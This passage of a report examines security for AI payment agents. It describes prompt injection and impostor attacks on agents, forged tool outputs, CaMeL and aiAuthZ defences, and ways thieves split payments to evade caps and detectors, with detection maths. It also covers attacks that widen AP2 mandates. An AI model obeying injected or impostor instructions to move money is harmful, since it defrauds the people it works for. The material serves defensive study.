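| 3 | One recipient, up to $500, with a daily cap | 15,969 | 0.1% |
| 4 | One recipient, up to $1,000, with an audit code | 34,972 | 79.4% |
| 5 | None | 22,320 | 25.3% |

The 79.4% mostly reflects the set-up. At Level 4, the agent had instructions to process documented transfers to one approved address. The transaction history showed earlier payments to that address, and a verification tool confirmed it. Agents sent money to a different address in only 25 of the 34,972 evaluations. Level 5 is also a poor measure of how easily the model is deceived, because the model had instructions to call the transfer tool and an assurance that a guard would intercept the call. Each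 attack ran only at the level it was written for, so comparing rows cannot separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the attacks.

The policy engine blocked payments to forbidden recipients but had almost no effect on how often models asked to pay. At Levels 2 to 4, models acting alone paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 evaluations. With the policy engine in place, this happened in none of 69,297, while 25,370 evaluations still included a successful payment. The 140 failures came from 24 of the 790 attack sessions at those levels, and one session accounted for 67 of them. Most involved a forged receipt, in which the attacker's message imitated the output of the bank's verification tool. This forgery deceived seven models at least once. It did not affect the policy engine's decisions because the engine compared the actual recipient with its list.

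Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, and a planned comparison with human judgements was never finished. But the main result is a count of executed transfers, which others can recompute from the released data. A bigger limitation for impersonation is that the check doesn't establish who requested the payment. If an impostor ordered a payment to an approved recipient, the benchmark would record it as permitted.

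### Would better models be enough?

The case for waiting for better models has become stronger. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every conflicting instruction hidden in a tool result, across 1,824 scenarios and five runs. Five of the 14 models Uchibeke tested never paid a forbidden recipient at Levels 2 to 4. A firm might reasonably ask why it needs anything else if it can choose one of these models.

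Success in one setting may not carry over to another. The agents Doug and Mira, which also ran on Claude Opus 4.6, carried out most of what strangers asked of them. The benchmark hid hostile text in a tool result while the model worked on a user's task, whereas the strangers simply made requests. Models also seem to struggle when there are many ranks of authority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored above 99% on tests with two ranks, but that GPT-5.4 scored only 39.4% on tests with many, where the best model scored 42.7%. Even a small firm's agent may have to rank an owner, suppliers, other companies' agents and perhaps a bookkeeper.

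It is also hard to choose a safe model in advance. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, tried eight attacks based on *Agents of Chaos* on 15 models. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight, while the most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, refused four. The test was strict, since one dangerous action in five attempts counted as a failure. Uchibeke found that no attack at Levels 2 to 4 succeeded against more than five of the 14 models, so changing models would probably protect a firm from a known attack but add little protection against the next one.

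No amount of training can also enable a model to tell the owner from an attacker when both send the same input. Suppose a thief picks up the owner's unlocked phone and types "pay the attached invoice", exactly as the owner would. The model has no basis for paying the owner's request and refusing the thief's. A more careful model could ask for confirmation, but that helps only if the answer has to come from something the thief doesn't hold. Better models should still make crude impersonation rarer.

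### Verifying the sender outside the model

Kodathala's system, aiAuthZ, tries to supply some of that evidence. Each user shares a secret key with a gateway, a separate server that the agent's tool calls must pass through. The user's software computes a short code from the key, the user's ID, the session's ID, a fingerprint of the message, a random number and the time. The gateway recomputes the code and rejects the message if the two codes differ, if the message is more than five minutes old, or if the random number has appeared before.

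The first verified message ties the session to its sender, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else in that session. Every later tool call must cite the most recent verified message, and the gateway applies its sender's permissions. A stranger can still claim to be Chris, and the model may still accept the claim, but the gateway will apply the stranger's permissions.

Kodathala rebuilt nine of the *Agents of Chaos* cases. The full system blocked all nine, and a version that checked only the details of each action blocked four. The five it missed involved a false identity and a tool that the owner was allowed to use. The reduced version didn't check who was asking, so it had to allow the tool for everyone or for nobody. This comparison shows what the identity check adds, but it is weaker evidence about rival products because Kodathala wrote both versions. In a separate test on simulated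 banking tasks, the gateway's rules, mainly a list of approved payees, blocked seven actions that would have helped an attacker, including payments and two password changes. The list also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee.

The gateway verifies who sent a message, but not whether the resulting payment is what that person intended. If Bob asks for a transfer and the agent takes the address from Melissa's planted note, the order is still authorised by Bob, and only a rule about recipients could stop it. The design also fails if the agent still has other tools that bypass the gateway. In the strictest configuration, the gateway stores the users' keys, the rules and the payment credentials. This makes it a single point of trust, because an attacker who compromises it can move the money without compromising anything else.

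### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) deals with the problem of Melissa's note by controlling what untrusted data can influence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it divides the work between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps to take. The other reads untrusted material, such as emails, but cannot use tools. If the owner asks the agent to pay an invoice, the program might find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make one payment. A hidden instruction to send the remaining balance elsewhere can't add a second payment, because the model that writes the program never reads it.

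The invoice could still contain the wrong account number. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system. Before each tool call, a policy uses the tags to allow or deny it. For example, a firm could require that account numbers come from its own supplier list and never from an email.

Evaluations differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks, with comparable performance on ordinary work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) repeated the tests and found that CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies on, but completed far fewer tasks. With the policies off, some attacks succeeded. One exploited a request to read a file and follow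 its instructions precisely, which gives control to whoever wrote the file. An owner who tells an agent to do whatever a supplier's letter asks creates the same vulnerability.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database. The coordinating agent treated the text as untrusted data, but included it in a request to the agent that sent messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's and emailed private information to an outside address. Bankrbot made a similar mistake when it accepted Grok's translation of a stranger's message as an order. The researchers' solution sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, 0.0% of attacks succeeded with this solution, compared with 0.2% when each agent ran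 CaMeL separately and 12.9% without CaMeL. It made the agents somewhat less useful, although the strongest models lost little.

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so an impostor who gains access to the user's channel can dictate the plan. Putting aiAuthZ in front of CaMeL would block an impostor who has only copied the owner's name. But a thief who controls the device holding the owner's message key could still send a correctly authenticated order, and CaMeL would carry it out as if it came from the owner.

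## How small payments escape detection

An impostor who has convinced the small firm's agent still has to avoid being noticed by a person. The firm reviews only payments above 200 dollars, so nobody looks at a payment of 190 dollars to a new supplier. A *sub-threshold payment* like this is too small to trigger a review, an extra check or a fraud alert. One such payment costs the firm little, so the damage depends on how many go out before somebody notices. The firm can estimate that number in advance and reduce it.

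Review thresholds exist because human review costs money. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, studied agents paying through x402, where the median payment was 0.7 cents. They assumed a human review costs one dollar, 143 times as much. Running their fraud detector over the test traffic cost 138 dollars, 123 of it for reviews, and protected only 18 dollars of payments. With the same error rates, the detector would break even at a median payment of around five cents.

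The small firm is well above that level. At one dollar per review, checking all 40 daily payments would cost 40 dollars a day, less than 2% of what the agent spends. But somebody would have to read every routine payment, which removes much of the reason for having the agent. People who approve routine requests all day also tend to stop reading them.

The threshold limits the size of each payment but not the number. A thief could empty the 50,000-dollar account with 264 payments of no more than 190 dollars each. If the agent kept to its usual 40 payments a day and all of them went to the thief, this would take just under a week. But the firm's rules don't limit the agent to 40 a day, and software can send 264 payments in minutes. Halving the threshold to 100 dollars would roughly double the number of payments needed, but an automated thief could easily make them, and the reviewer would have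 to check more genuine payments.

### How much a cap leaves exposed

The firm could instead limit the total that leaves the account in a given period, provided that the agent can't change or bypass the limit. But a limit over a short period can still allow large losses. For example, a limit of 200 dollars every ten minutes permits 28,800 dollars a day, which is twelve times the agent's normal spending and enough to empty the account in under two days.

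A daily limit controls the total better but does not limit how fast the money leaves. Wang (2026) acknowledges in *AESP*, a proposed payment protocol for agents, that a burst of payments can use up the remaining daily budget within seconds. If a 3,000-dollar cap resets at midnight, an attacker can also take 6,000 dollars in the few minutes around the reset. Wang's design avoids this by counting spending over the previous 24 hours, and adds limits for the previous seven days and the calendar month.

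A daily cap also gives the firm a way to calculate its exposure. Let *C* be the cap, *N* the normal daily spending and *D* the number of days until somebody detects the theft and stops the agent. If genuine payments continue as usual, the thief can use only the room left under the cap:

hidden loss ≤ (*C* − *N*) × *D*

With a daily cap of 3,000 dollars and normal spending of 2,400, a thief can take at most 600 dollars a day unnoticed. If the firm compares its payments with its invoices weekly, the loss could reach 4,200 dollars. If it compares them monthly and keeps topping up the account, the loss could reach 18,000 dollars. Without top-ups, the account would be empty after less than 17 days instead of nearly 21, and the thief would have taken 10,000 dollars.

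Lowering the cap reduces the loss but blocks more genuine payments. Suppose the agent's daily total roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 dollars. Genuine spending would then exceed a 3,000-dollar cap about one day in 44. A 2,700-dollar cap would halve the hidden loss to 300 dollars a day, but genuine spending would exceed it about one day in six. The firm can reduce *D* without blocking more genuine payments by checking its payments more often.

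The bound doesn't cover a thief who diverts genuine payments. If a false note in the agent's memory replaces a supplier's account number with the thief's, as in the ElizaOS experiments, the thief receives money the firm was going to spend anyway. The daily total stays the same, so no limit on it will help. The firm usually discovers the theft when the supplier complains, possibly weeks after the due date.

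### Detecting a small, steady excess

A thief who takes 600 dollars a day keeps the firm's spending at or near its cap without clearly breaking any rule. Each day looks like a busy but possible one. Several such days in a row are much less likely, and *cumulative-sum detection* uses this by carrying each day's excess over to the next. If *x*ₜ is the amount spent on day *t* and *m* is the normal mean, the running score is:

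*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *m* − *k*)

The allowance *k* is the extra spending that the firm tolerates each day. The score rises on days when spending exceeds the mean by more than *k*. It falls on other days, but never below zero, so a month of low spending can't hide a later theft. The firm investigates when the score exceeds an alarm level, *h*.

Take *m* = 2,400 dollars, *k* = 150 and *h* = 1,500. An extra 600 dollars a day, minus the allowance of 150, adds 450 to the score each day. Ignoring ordinary variation, the score rises to 450, 900, 1,350 and 1,800, so the alarm sounds on the fourth day, when the firm has lost 2,400 dollars. A rule that checked each day separately and allowed 3,000 dollars would never have raised an alarm.

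An extra 100 dollars a day is much harder to catch. It is smaller than the allowance, so the score falls by 50 on an average day. The alarm sounds only when several expensive days happen to fall close together. If daily totals are independent and follow a bell curve, the average wait is about 85 days, by a standard approximation. By then the firm would have lost around 8,500 dollars, far more than it would lose to the faster theft.

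The obvious response is to lower the alarm level, but that produces more false alarms. The same assumptions give these averages:

| Alarm level *h* | Days between false alarms | Days to detect an extra $600 a day | Days to detect an extra $100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | 120 | 2.7 | 30 |
| $1,200 | 340 | 3.3 | 50 |
| $1,500 | 930 | 4.0 | 85 |

Monitoring one agent at the lowest level produces about three false alarms a year, which seems tolerable. A company that monitors 1,000 similar agents separately would get about eight a day at that level and about one a day at the highest. Somebody has to check the recent payments after each alarm, and if the company suspends the agent during the check, suppliers wait for their money. Staff who have investigated many false alarms may also look less carefully at the next one.

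Adjusting the allowance *k* helps only a little. It is usually set to half the excess that the firm most wants to detect, so *k* = 150 suits a theft of 300 dollars a day. With *k* = 50, and *h* raised to keep false alarms equally rare, a theft of 100 dollars a day would still go undetected for about 55 days. That amount is only a third of the ordinary daily variation, so it takes many days of data to tell the two apart. Checking payments against invoices once a month would limit the loss to about 3,000 dollars, so a firm has good reason to keep doing this alongside the automatic alarm.

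Real spending is also less regular than the calculation assumes. Rent and subscriptions fall due on particular days, which makes expensive days cluster. A legitimate 10% rise in spending would also set off the alarm after about two weeks. The firm could keep updating the mean from recent payments, but then a slow theft would gradually become part of the mean. Srivastava and Paul warn that a patient seller can shift the baseline of any detector that relies on past behaviour. It is safer for a person to approve each change to the mean.

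### Why agents weaken the usual signals

Banks look for more than unusual spending totals. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a payment provider skip extra authentication for a payment it considers low-risk, but only if it finds none of six warning signs: abnormal spending, unusual information about the payer's device or software, malware, a known type of fraud, an abnormal location for the payer and a high-risk location for the payee.

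When someone impersonates the owner, the agent triggers few of these six signs, because it still pays from its usual server with its own credential. The most promising are therefore the spending pattern and anything the provider knows about the payee or the type of fraud. Srivastava and Paul compare this with what the payments industry calls *first-party fraud*, in which the authorised party itself causes the loss.

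Agents' spending is odd by human standards. If a card makes 50 small purchases in a minute, its owner has probably lost the card. An agent that buys data one query at a time may buy at that rate all day, and payment systems with low fees make this practical. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of a 30-cent card fee, which would take nearly all of a 31-cent payment. x402 has no such fixed fee.

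A bank can still compare an agent's behaviour with its past behaviour, and a payments agent with regular suppliers may be more predictable than a person. But a new agent has no history to compare with, which matters more now that owners often put agents to work within minutes of funding them. Srivastava and Paul point out that refusing every payment from an agent without a history would shut out every new customer.

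### What one detector caught

Agentic Commerce Bench is the most direct test of these ideas. Srivastava and Paul generated artificial payment sessions using data on 1,647 real service operations and 1,068 settlements, then added twenty kinds of fraud. Some broke an explicit rule, some kept every payment within the rules and were detectable only as a pattern, and some involved a genuine seller that took too much. The rest arose in the agent's own reasoning, such as when it obeyed an injected instruction.

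They set the detector's thresholds using honest traffic alone, aiming to flag no more than 10% of it. In the main test the detector flagged 6.5% of honest sessions, and in two repetitions 7.6% and 7.2%. Fixing the false-alarm rate first makes the detection rates meaningful, since a detector that flagged everything would catch every fraud. The results most relevant to small payments were:

| Pattern in the session | Share flagged |
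|---|---|
| A payment above the agent's own limit | 90% |
| Payments that ratchet upwards | 89% |
| Structuring: splitting a sum to stay under a limit | 53% |
| An unusually rapid series of payments | 11% |
| A substituted payee | 6% |
| Payments spread over changing payees | 0% |
| Honest session | 6.5% |

Eight of the twenty kinds of fraud, including the substituted and changing payees, were flagged no more often than honest traffic. Each kind had only about 30 examples, so the rate for any one kind could be off by about 19 percentage points. The contrast between 90% and 11% is still too large to be sampling error. It is consistent with the idea that speed is little evidence of fraud when the payer is an agent, although the researchers did not test why the rapid payments were missed.

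Even for structuring, where the detector caught 53% of cases, most alarms would be false if theft is rare. If a service handled 1,000 honest sessions and one structuring session a day, the detector would flag about 65 honest sessions a day and catch the thief about every other day, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged sessions would be theft. Reviewing more sessions would catch more fraud overall. Across all the kinds tested, the detector caught 26% of fraud when it could flag 1% of honest traffic and 69% when it could flag 20%.

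Srivastava and Paul also tried garak, a widely used scanner that tests whether someone can manipulate a language model. It did not flag the sentence "I'll split this into three payments to stay under the per-transaction limit", because it checks for attempts to break the model's safety training. A language model acting as a judge detected the evasion, but it also flagged 13.3% of legitimate reasoning. Neither tool would help much if an agent were deceived into treating the payments as 264 ordinary invoices, because the agent's reasoning would contain no plan to evade anything.

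Both researchers work at Gordon AI, which makes the detector, but they have little incentive to invent results this poor. A more serious limitation is that the sessions were artificial and the simulated thieves did not adapt to the detector. The benchmark is also weak evidence about slow theft. Letting the detector remember an agent's earlier sessions left every result unchanged to three decimal places, which suggests that each simulated fraud was visible within one session. The 53% is no guide to how often a detector would notice the theft of 100 dollars a day over three months.

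Reviewing every tiny payment costs too much, so Srivastava and Paul recommend that a person examine the agent once enough evidence has accumulated against it. Cumulative-sum detection is one way to add up that evidence.

### Which payments to add together

A running total protects the firm only if it includes the right payments. In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) describe a purchasing agent that may spend up to 100 dollars at a time and 250 dollars a day. It makes three purchases of 90 dollars, each within the first limit, but their 270-dollar total exceeds the second. The researchers call this a "cumulative sum violation". A check that examines one purchase at a time can't detect it, however accurate, because it needs information about the other purchases.

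This can happen without an attacker. In the examples from Kurady and colleagues, every component does its job correctly, and none has been assigned to keep the total. Their argument is conceptual, but Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* that supports it. They told language models to move 600 units of money under a daily limit of 500. In 30 tasks they instructed the models to try splitting the transfer, and in another 30 they pushed them towards changing the limit or their own privileges. A further 30 tasks were legitimate.

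With four of the five models that produced results, rules applied to each action separately stopped only half of the 60 attacks. A language model acting as judge stopped between 43% and 100%, depending on the model under test. A third system kept a running total and used a logic solver to check each proposed action against the rules. It stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate task. In one case, it allowed a transfer of 350 and then refused one of 250 because that would have brought the total to 600.

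Wu and colleagues present the test as an illustration. It is too small and simple to predict performance in a real company, but it does isolate the value of memory. The solver took less than half a millisecond, though simply adding up the payments would have caught the split transfer just as well.

A firm with several agents, accounts or currencies also has to decide which payments to count together under one cap. If the small firm ran a second identical agent with its own cap of 3,000 dollars, the hidden loss could double to 1,200 dollars a day. If the two agents' spending varies independently, they will rarely have expensive days together, so a joint cap of about 5,650 dollars would block genuine payments no more often than a single agent's cap does. That joint cap would leave room for a hidden loss of about 850 dollars a day.

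Wang's protocol handles one version of this problem by deducting whatever a subordinate agent spends from its parent's budget, so creating more agents doesn't raise the total they can spend. It also reserves the amount when it checks the budget. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both be approved against the same remaining 200 dollars. But the protocol keeps a separate total for each currency or token and never combines them, so an owner who allowed 3,000 dollars a day in each of two stablecoins would have allowed 6,000 dollars a day overall.

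Totals for each payee reveal thefts that are small relative to the firm's overall spending. An extra 600 dollars a day is hard to see in a daily total of 2,400 but obvious if it all goes to a new supplier. The firm should total payments by receiving account rather than supplier name, because a thief can change a supplier's account number without changing the name.

A thief can get around this by creating new blockchain addresses for free and spreading the money among them, a pattern that the detector in Agentic Commerce Bench missed completely. To limit this, the firm can keep one total for all new payees. Suppose it normally pays them 100 dollars a day and sets a cap of 250. By the same formula as before, a thief could hide at most 150 dollars a day in payments to new addresses, no matter how many there were. A payee should stop counting as new only when a person has checked it, since otherwise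 the thief could wait until the addresses no longer counted as new.

Totalling small payments depends on recognising which ones belong together. Kurady and colleagues note that one party can use aliases and multiple accounts to split its activity into several totals, each harmless on its own, and that better payment records don't solve this.

### Older rules against splitting payments

Banks and lawmakers dealt with divided payments long before AI agents. US banks must report cash transactions of more than 10,000 dollars, so people with illegal cash have a reason to deposit it in smaller amounts. The federal regulation *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions* (eCFR) therefore prohibits *structuring*, which means arranging transactions to avoid the report.

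The FFIEC's *Appendix G*, from a manual for US bank examiners, quotes the legal definition of structuring, which covers cash transactions "in any amount, at one or more financial institutions, on one or more days", if their purpose is to evade the report. Someone can therefore break the law without exceeding 10,000 dollars at any bank on any day. Lawmakers based the offence on the purpose of the whole series rather than lowering the reporting threshold, which people would have evaded by dividing their cash into smaller amounts.

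The purpose of a customer's payments is hard to prove from their amounts. The manual warns that a customer who deposits 9,900 dollars on Monday and again on Wednesday may have done nothing wrong, and tells banks to look at the account's history and what they know about the customer. It also lists clues that connect transactions, such as money orders with consecutive numbers or the same handwriting. For agent payments, the equivalent might be dozens of new payees that forward their money to one address. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, requires banks to have systems that identify this kind of suspicious activity.

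Reporting thresholds still have drawbacks, and the Treasury is considering raising them, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The structuring rules apply to cash and would not cover the agent's stablecoin payments, but they are a useful precedent for judging a series of payments as a whole.

The European Union's regulation on payment authentication normally requires *strong customer authentication*, which combines at least two of three things: something the payer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Article 16 lets a provider skip this for a remote payment of up to 30 euros, so that small purchases stay convenient. The exemption ends once earlier payments since the last strong authentication exceed 100 euros in total or five in number, depending on which limit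 the provider applies.

This combines a per-payment threshold with a running total, which keeps the possible loss small. Read literally, the limits count only previous payments, so one more could bring the unauthenticated total to 130 euros under the first limit or 180 euros under the second. Article 11 applies the same method to contactless payments in shops, with limits of 50 euros per payment and 150 euros or five payments in total.

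The rule leaves two gaps that matter for an agent. First, each strong authentication resets the count, so an owner who confirms a genuine purchase every morning also gives an impostor a fresh allowance every morning. Second, the European Banking Authority's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits* explains that people authorised to use an account share the account holder's limits, but that the provider calculates them separately for each payment instrument. An account with three cards therefore has three allowances. A firm that gives each of its agents a card would need to keep its own total for all of them.

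Other exemptions in the regulation have no cumulative limit. A provider may skip strong authentication for payments to anyone on the payer's list of trusted beneficiaries, although creating or changing that list requires it. Companies that pay through dedicated corporate systems can also be exempt if regulators accept that those systems are equally secure. The 100-euro limit may therefore not protect a business's agent.

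### Whether thieves have done this to agents

No documented theft from an AI agent appears to have used a long series of small payments. In the known cases, large sums moved all at once or nearly so. Grok's wallet lost its tokens in a single transfer, Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent its tokens away in one transfer, and AIxbt's attacker queued only two prompts. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) observes that a check on the amount or recipient could have identified both the Grok and Lobstar Wilde payments as violations, whatever led the agent to make them.

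The lack of cases is weak evidence that the risk is small. A thief has no reason to split a payment when one large transfer will go through, and these agents' wallets evidently allowed one. Splitting becomes worthwhile once owners limit the size of each payment, as the small firm has done. Srivastava and Paul note that structuring and overcharging are familiar frauds in card payments, so thieves would not need new methods. Small thefts are also the least likely to be reported. A firm that loses 100 dollars a day may record the loss as ordinary spending on suppliers, and a blockchain shows only a series of valid payments.

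## Limits enforced outside the agent

A rule that the agent cannot edit still holds after someone has deceived the agent. Suppose the small firm's wallet service refuses payments to any address not on the firm's supplier list. Even an impostor who completely convinced the agent could not get a transfer to an unlisted address. A policy engine applying such a rule compares amounts and addresses, so a persuasive message has no effect on it, as the APort Vault contest showed.

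A spending limit has to be enforced where the payment is made. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for under 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent still holds an access token that the person approved weeks earlier, and the token permits purchases, so if the agent places an order, the retailer accepts it. The instruction not to buy exists only in the agent provider's system. Similarly, a sentence in the payments agent's prompt that forbids payments above 200 dollars can't prevent them, but a wallet that refuses to sign them can.

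### What the rules can check

AESP, the protocol that Wang proposes, has a fairly complete set of rules. Its policy engine checks the amount, the time of day, the recipient, the blockchain, the type of operation, whether the agent has paid before, the balance that would remain, and the running totals for the day, week and month. If a request fails, the owner has to review it. The small firm could use the main rules like this:

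| Rule | Possible setting | What an impostor could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Payee list | Known suppliers only | Order goods from a listed supplier and collect them |
| Cap per payment | $200 | Make many payments |
| Cumulative cap | $3,000 a day | Use the room that genuine payments leave |
| Time window | Weekdays, 9 to 5 | Wait until 9 |
| First-payment review | A person checks each new supplier | Send a small, plausible first invoice |

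The payee list does the most to stop an impostor, who usually wants the money sent to their own address. It also creates the most work, because someone has to add every new supplier.

Cumulative caps work better if the firm sets them over several periods. Normal spending is 16,800 dollars a week. If daily totals vary independently, with the standard deviation of 300 dollars assumed earlier, high and low days partly cancel out, and the weekly standard deviation is about 794 dollars (300 × √7). A weekly cap of 18,400 dollars would block genuine payments about one week in 44 and leave a thief 1,600 dollars a week, compared with 4,200 under the daily cap alone. A 30-day cap of 75,300 dollars would leave 3,300 instead of 18,000. A firm whose bills arrive in clusters would need looser caps.

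In Wang's design, the first-payment review applies only if the agent has never made a successful payment under the policy. If one policy covers all suppliers, a person reviews only the agent's first payment, even if a later one goes to an unfamiliar payee. To guard against that, the firm would need a separate policy for each supplier, or a payee list as well.

In Wang's design, an agent can also have several policies, and a payment goes through if any one of them permits it. An owner can therefore add a special arrangement for one supplier without rewriting the other policies. But a forgotten emergency policy that allows 5,000 dollars to any address would let such a payment through even if none of the stricter policies permitted it.

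### Where the rules run

A card issuer, a wallet provider or a smart contract can enforce these limits. A wallet provider can apply more complex rules than the issuer of a restricted card token, but only to requests that pass through its service. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain, and here it holds the money itself. It applies its rules to anyone who uses the agent's key, including a thief who has copied it, but it can check only what is on the blockchain, so it can't compare a payment with an invoice.

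The agent must have no way to sign payments that bypasses the rules, wherever they run. Wang states this as an assumption and accepts that the protection disappears if a compromised agent can call the signing function directly. The policy engine must also read the amount and recipient from the payment itself, because a deceived agent may describe the payment wrongly. It must keep the rules and running totals in storage that the agent's software can't write to, which rules out any file the agent can edit on its own machine.

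Circle applies limits at the wallet provider. Besides the daily and monthly limits and recipient lists mentioned earlier, the owner can set limits per payment and per week and list the contracts that the agent may call. The default transfer limit is 100 USDC a month. That would cover only one of the small firm's average payments of 60 dollars, so the firm would have to set its own limits almost immediately.

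Circle recommends a transfer limit that covers every supported blockchain, plus a list of permitted contracts on each blockchain the agent uses. But a plain transfer of USDC doesn't need an entry on the contract list, so an impostor could still get the agent to send money to a stranger, up to the limit. To prevent this, the owner has to add a separate list of permitted recipients for each blockchain.

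Approvals are another weak point. An approval gives another address an *allowance*, a standing right to take tokens from the wallet. Circle counts the full approved amount against the transfer limit and can restrict who receives the approval. But its rules cover only requests sent through Circle, so whoever holds an existing allowance can spend it without those checks.

Until recently, the standard software for x402 had no default payment limit. The Hacker News' *Critical x402 SDK Flaw* (2026) reports that the client took the first payment option a server offered, whatever the amount. A hostile server could ask for the wallet's full balance of a supported token, and an agent that signed automatically would sign the payment unless its developer had added a limit. New versions released on 18 August 2026 cap each payment at one dollar by default and accept only recognised dollar stablecoins.

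The security firm V12 published the problem on 22 October as one of 25 flaws it had found in the x402 code, three of them critical. One of the other critical flaws let a hostile server get an agent's signature on a login message for a different website. The third let a buyer on the Solana blockchain get goods without paying. V12 tested the flaws locally, and neither it nor the foundation that maintains the software has reported an attack.

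The foundation issued no security advisory for the three flaws, so developers who rely on automatic warnings may still be running the old client. The new cap doesn't limit the number of payments, and it is part of the client software, which some agents may be able to reconfigure.

### From the owner's mandate to the agent's payment

The rules described so far apply to a single wallet or card. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, attaches the owner's limits to a purchase so that the other companies involved can check them. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate, which covers how it pays. Each can be *open*, stating limits for a future purchase, or *closed*, approving one exact purchase.

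Suppose the owner of the small firm wants the agent to buy printer supplies without asking each time:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Both include the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use them.
2. A *trusted surface*, which is a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model, shows the drafts to the owner. If the owner approves, the owner's credential, or a key held by a provider that the other companies trust, signs them.
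3. The owner leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a statement of its contents and price.
4. The agent writes a closed version of each mandate and signs both with its own key. Both contain the same fingerprint of the merchant's statement, so nobody can use the payment for a different order.
5. The *credential provider*, which supplies the firm's payment details, compares the closed payment mandate with the owner's limits. If they match, it issues a credential for this payment.
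6. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this order. The payment goes through, and both sides return signed receipts.

If the owner is present, they approve the finished order on the trusted surface and the agent's key signs nothing. In both cases, every check has to run in ordinary code, even at a company that otherwise uses language models.

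AP2 gives some protection against impersonation, because an impostor who has only persuaded the agent in a chat can't produce the signature in step 2. But the impostor can still use any open mandate the owner has already signed. The specification therefore recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the agent could reasonably have finished the task.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits that an owner can set, including permitted payees, a range for each payment, a range of dates, a frequency and a total budget. A signed mandate can state a budget of 1,000 dollars, but it can't record how much the agent has already spent, so whoever checks the mandate has to keep a running total of approved payments. If a company checks the signature but keeps no total, the agent can spend 900 dollars repeatedly. Two companies that each count only their own payments could each allow the full 1,000.

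AP2's rule on reusing mandates has a similar weakness. To stop an agent from approving several orders with one open mandate, AP2 forbids it to present another until it has received a rejection for the previous one. But the agent must enforce this rule itself, and an attacker may have deceived it. The rule protects the owner only if the merchant or the credential provider also records which mandates the agent has used.

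### How an attacker can widen a mandate

The agent drafts the mandate that the owner signs, so an attacker can try to influence the draft. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a user who asks for one camera at no more than 50 dollars. The agent's helper compares each draft with the user's request, but a software update has weakened the helper's instructions, so it accepts differences that seem to have a good reason.

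To justify a higher ceiling, the merchant states in its catalogue that a 50-dollar purchase may need up to 80 dollars of "headroom", and its price tool returns a range of 50 to 80 dollars without naming a payee. The agent copies the range into the draft mandate and leaves out the restriction on payees. The helper does not object. The trusted surface shows the user the higher ceiling and the missing restriction, but presents them as normal for a checkout, and the user signs. The merchant then charges 80 dollars for the camera, and the payment is within the mandate with every signature valid.

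In Aviv and colleagues' solution, a fixed rule makes the decision instead of the language model. The rule compares the draft with the user's stated limit, and the trusted surface rejects a higher maximum or a missing payee restriction unless the user has explicitly agreed to it. This works when the user has stated a number, but the rule has nothing to compare the draft with if the user says only "buy what we need".

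In another of their demonstrations, a merchant's competitor deceives the credential provider. The competitor runs a tool server on a platform that shopping agents, merchants and the credential provider share. It gives its tool a name very close to the real one, so it receives some of the agents' requests and learns the identifiers of live transactions. It then uses those identifiers to call functions reserved for the credential provider. Although the provider is a check outside the agent, it answers for the same reason a deceived agent would, because it accepts a legitimate channel as proof of the caller's identity.

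In total, the researchers list 48 threats and rate eight of them high in at least one type of deployment. Each rating averages two scores out of ten and multiplies the result by 0.97, because the attacks were demonstrations and not known crimes. The first score measures the severity of the flaw. The second adds up ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy and use of memory, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. For the poisoned catalogue, the calculation is:

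(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2

A high rating starts at 7.0. Replaying a mandate in a system with several agents scored 6.7, and half a point more on a single feature would have made it high too, so the count of eight high ratings depends on some close judgements. The demonstrations are better evidence, though the researchers ran them on a system they built themselves because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available.

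Aviv and colleagues report that Debi and colleagues used hidden instructions to manipulate product rankings and extract user data from a shopping agent built on the first version of AP2, despite its signed mandates. Lan and colleagues found ways to reuse a mandate in that version or attach it to a different transaction. The second version added defences against replay.

Jiang and colleagues have built a formal model of AP2, x402 and two other protocols, which allows mathematical checks of the messages the parties exchange. According to You and colleagues, existing analyses of such protocols identify the payee by a merchant's name or accept the address the merchant supplies. Those analyses therefore do not establish what the wallet's own signature allows.

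### When a signature permits more than it shows

*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* uses a coffee subscription to examine this question. A buyer lets an agent pay a coffee merchant up to 25 USDC by Friday. The agent asks the wallet to sign a *permit*, a type of message that many tokens accept. The permit shows the merchant's address, 25 USDC and a Friday deadline, exactly as the buyer instructed.

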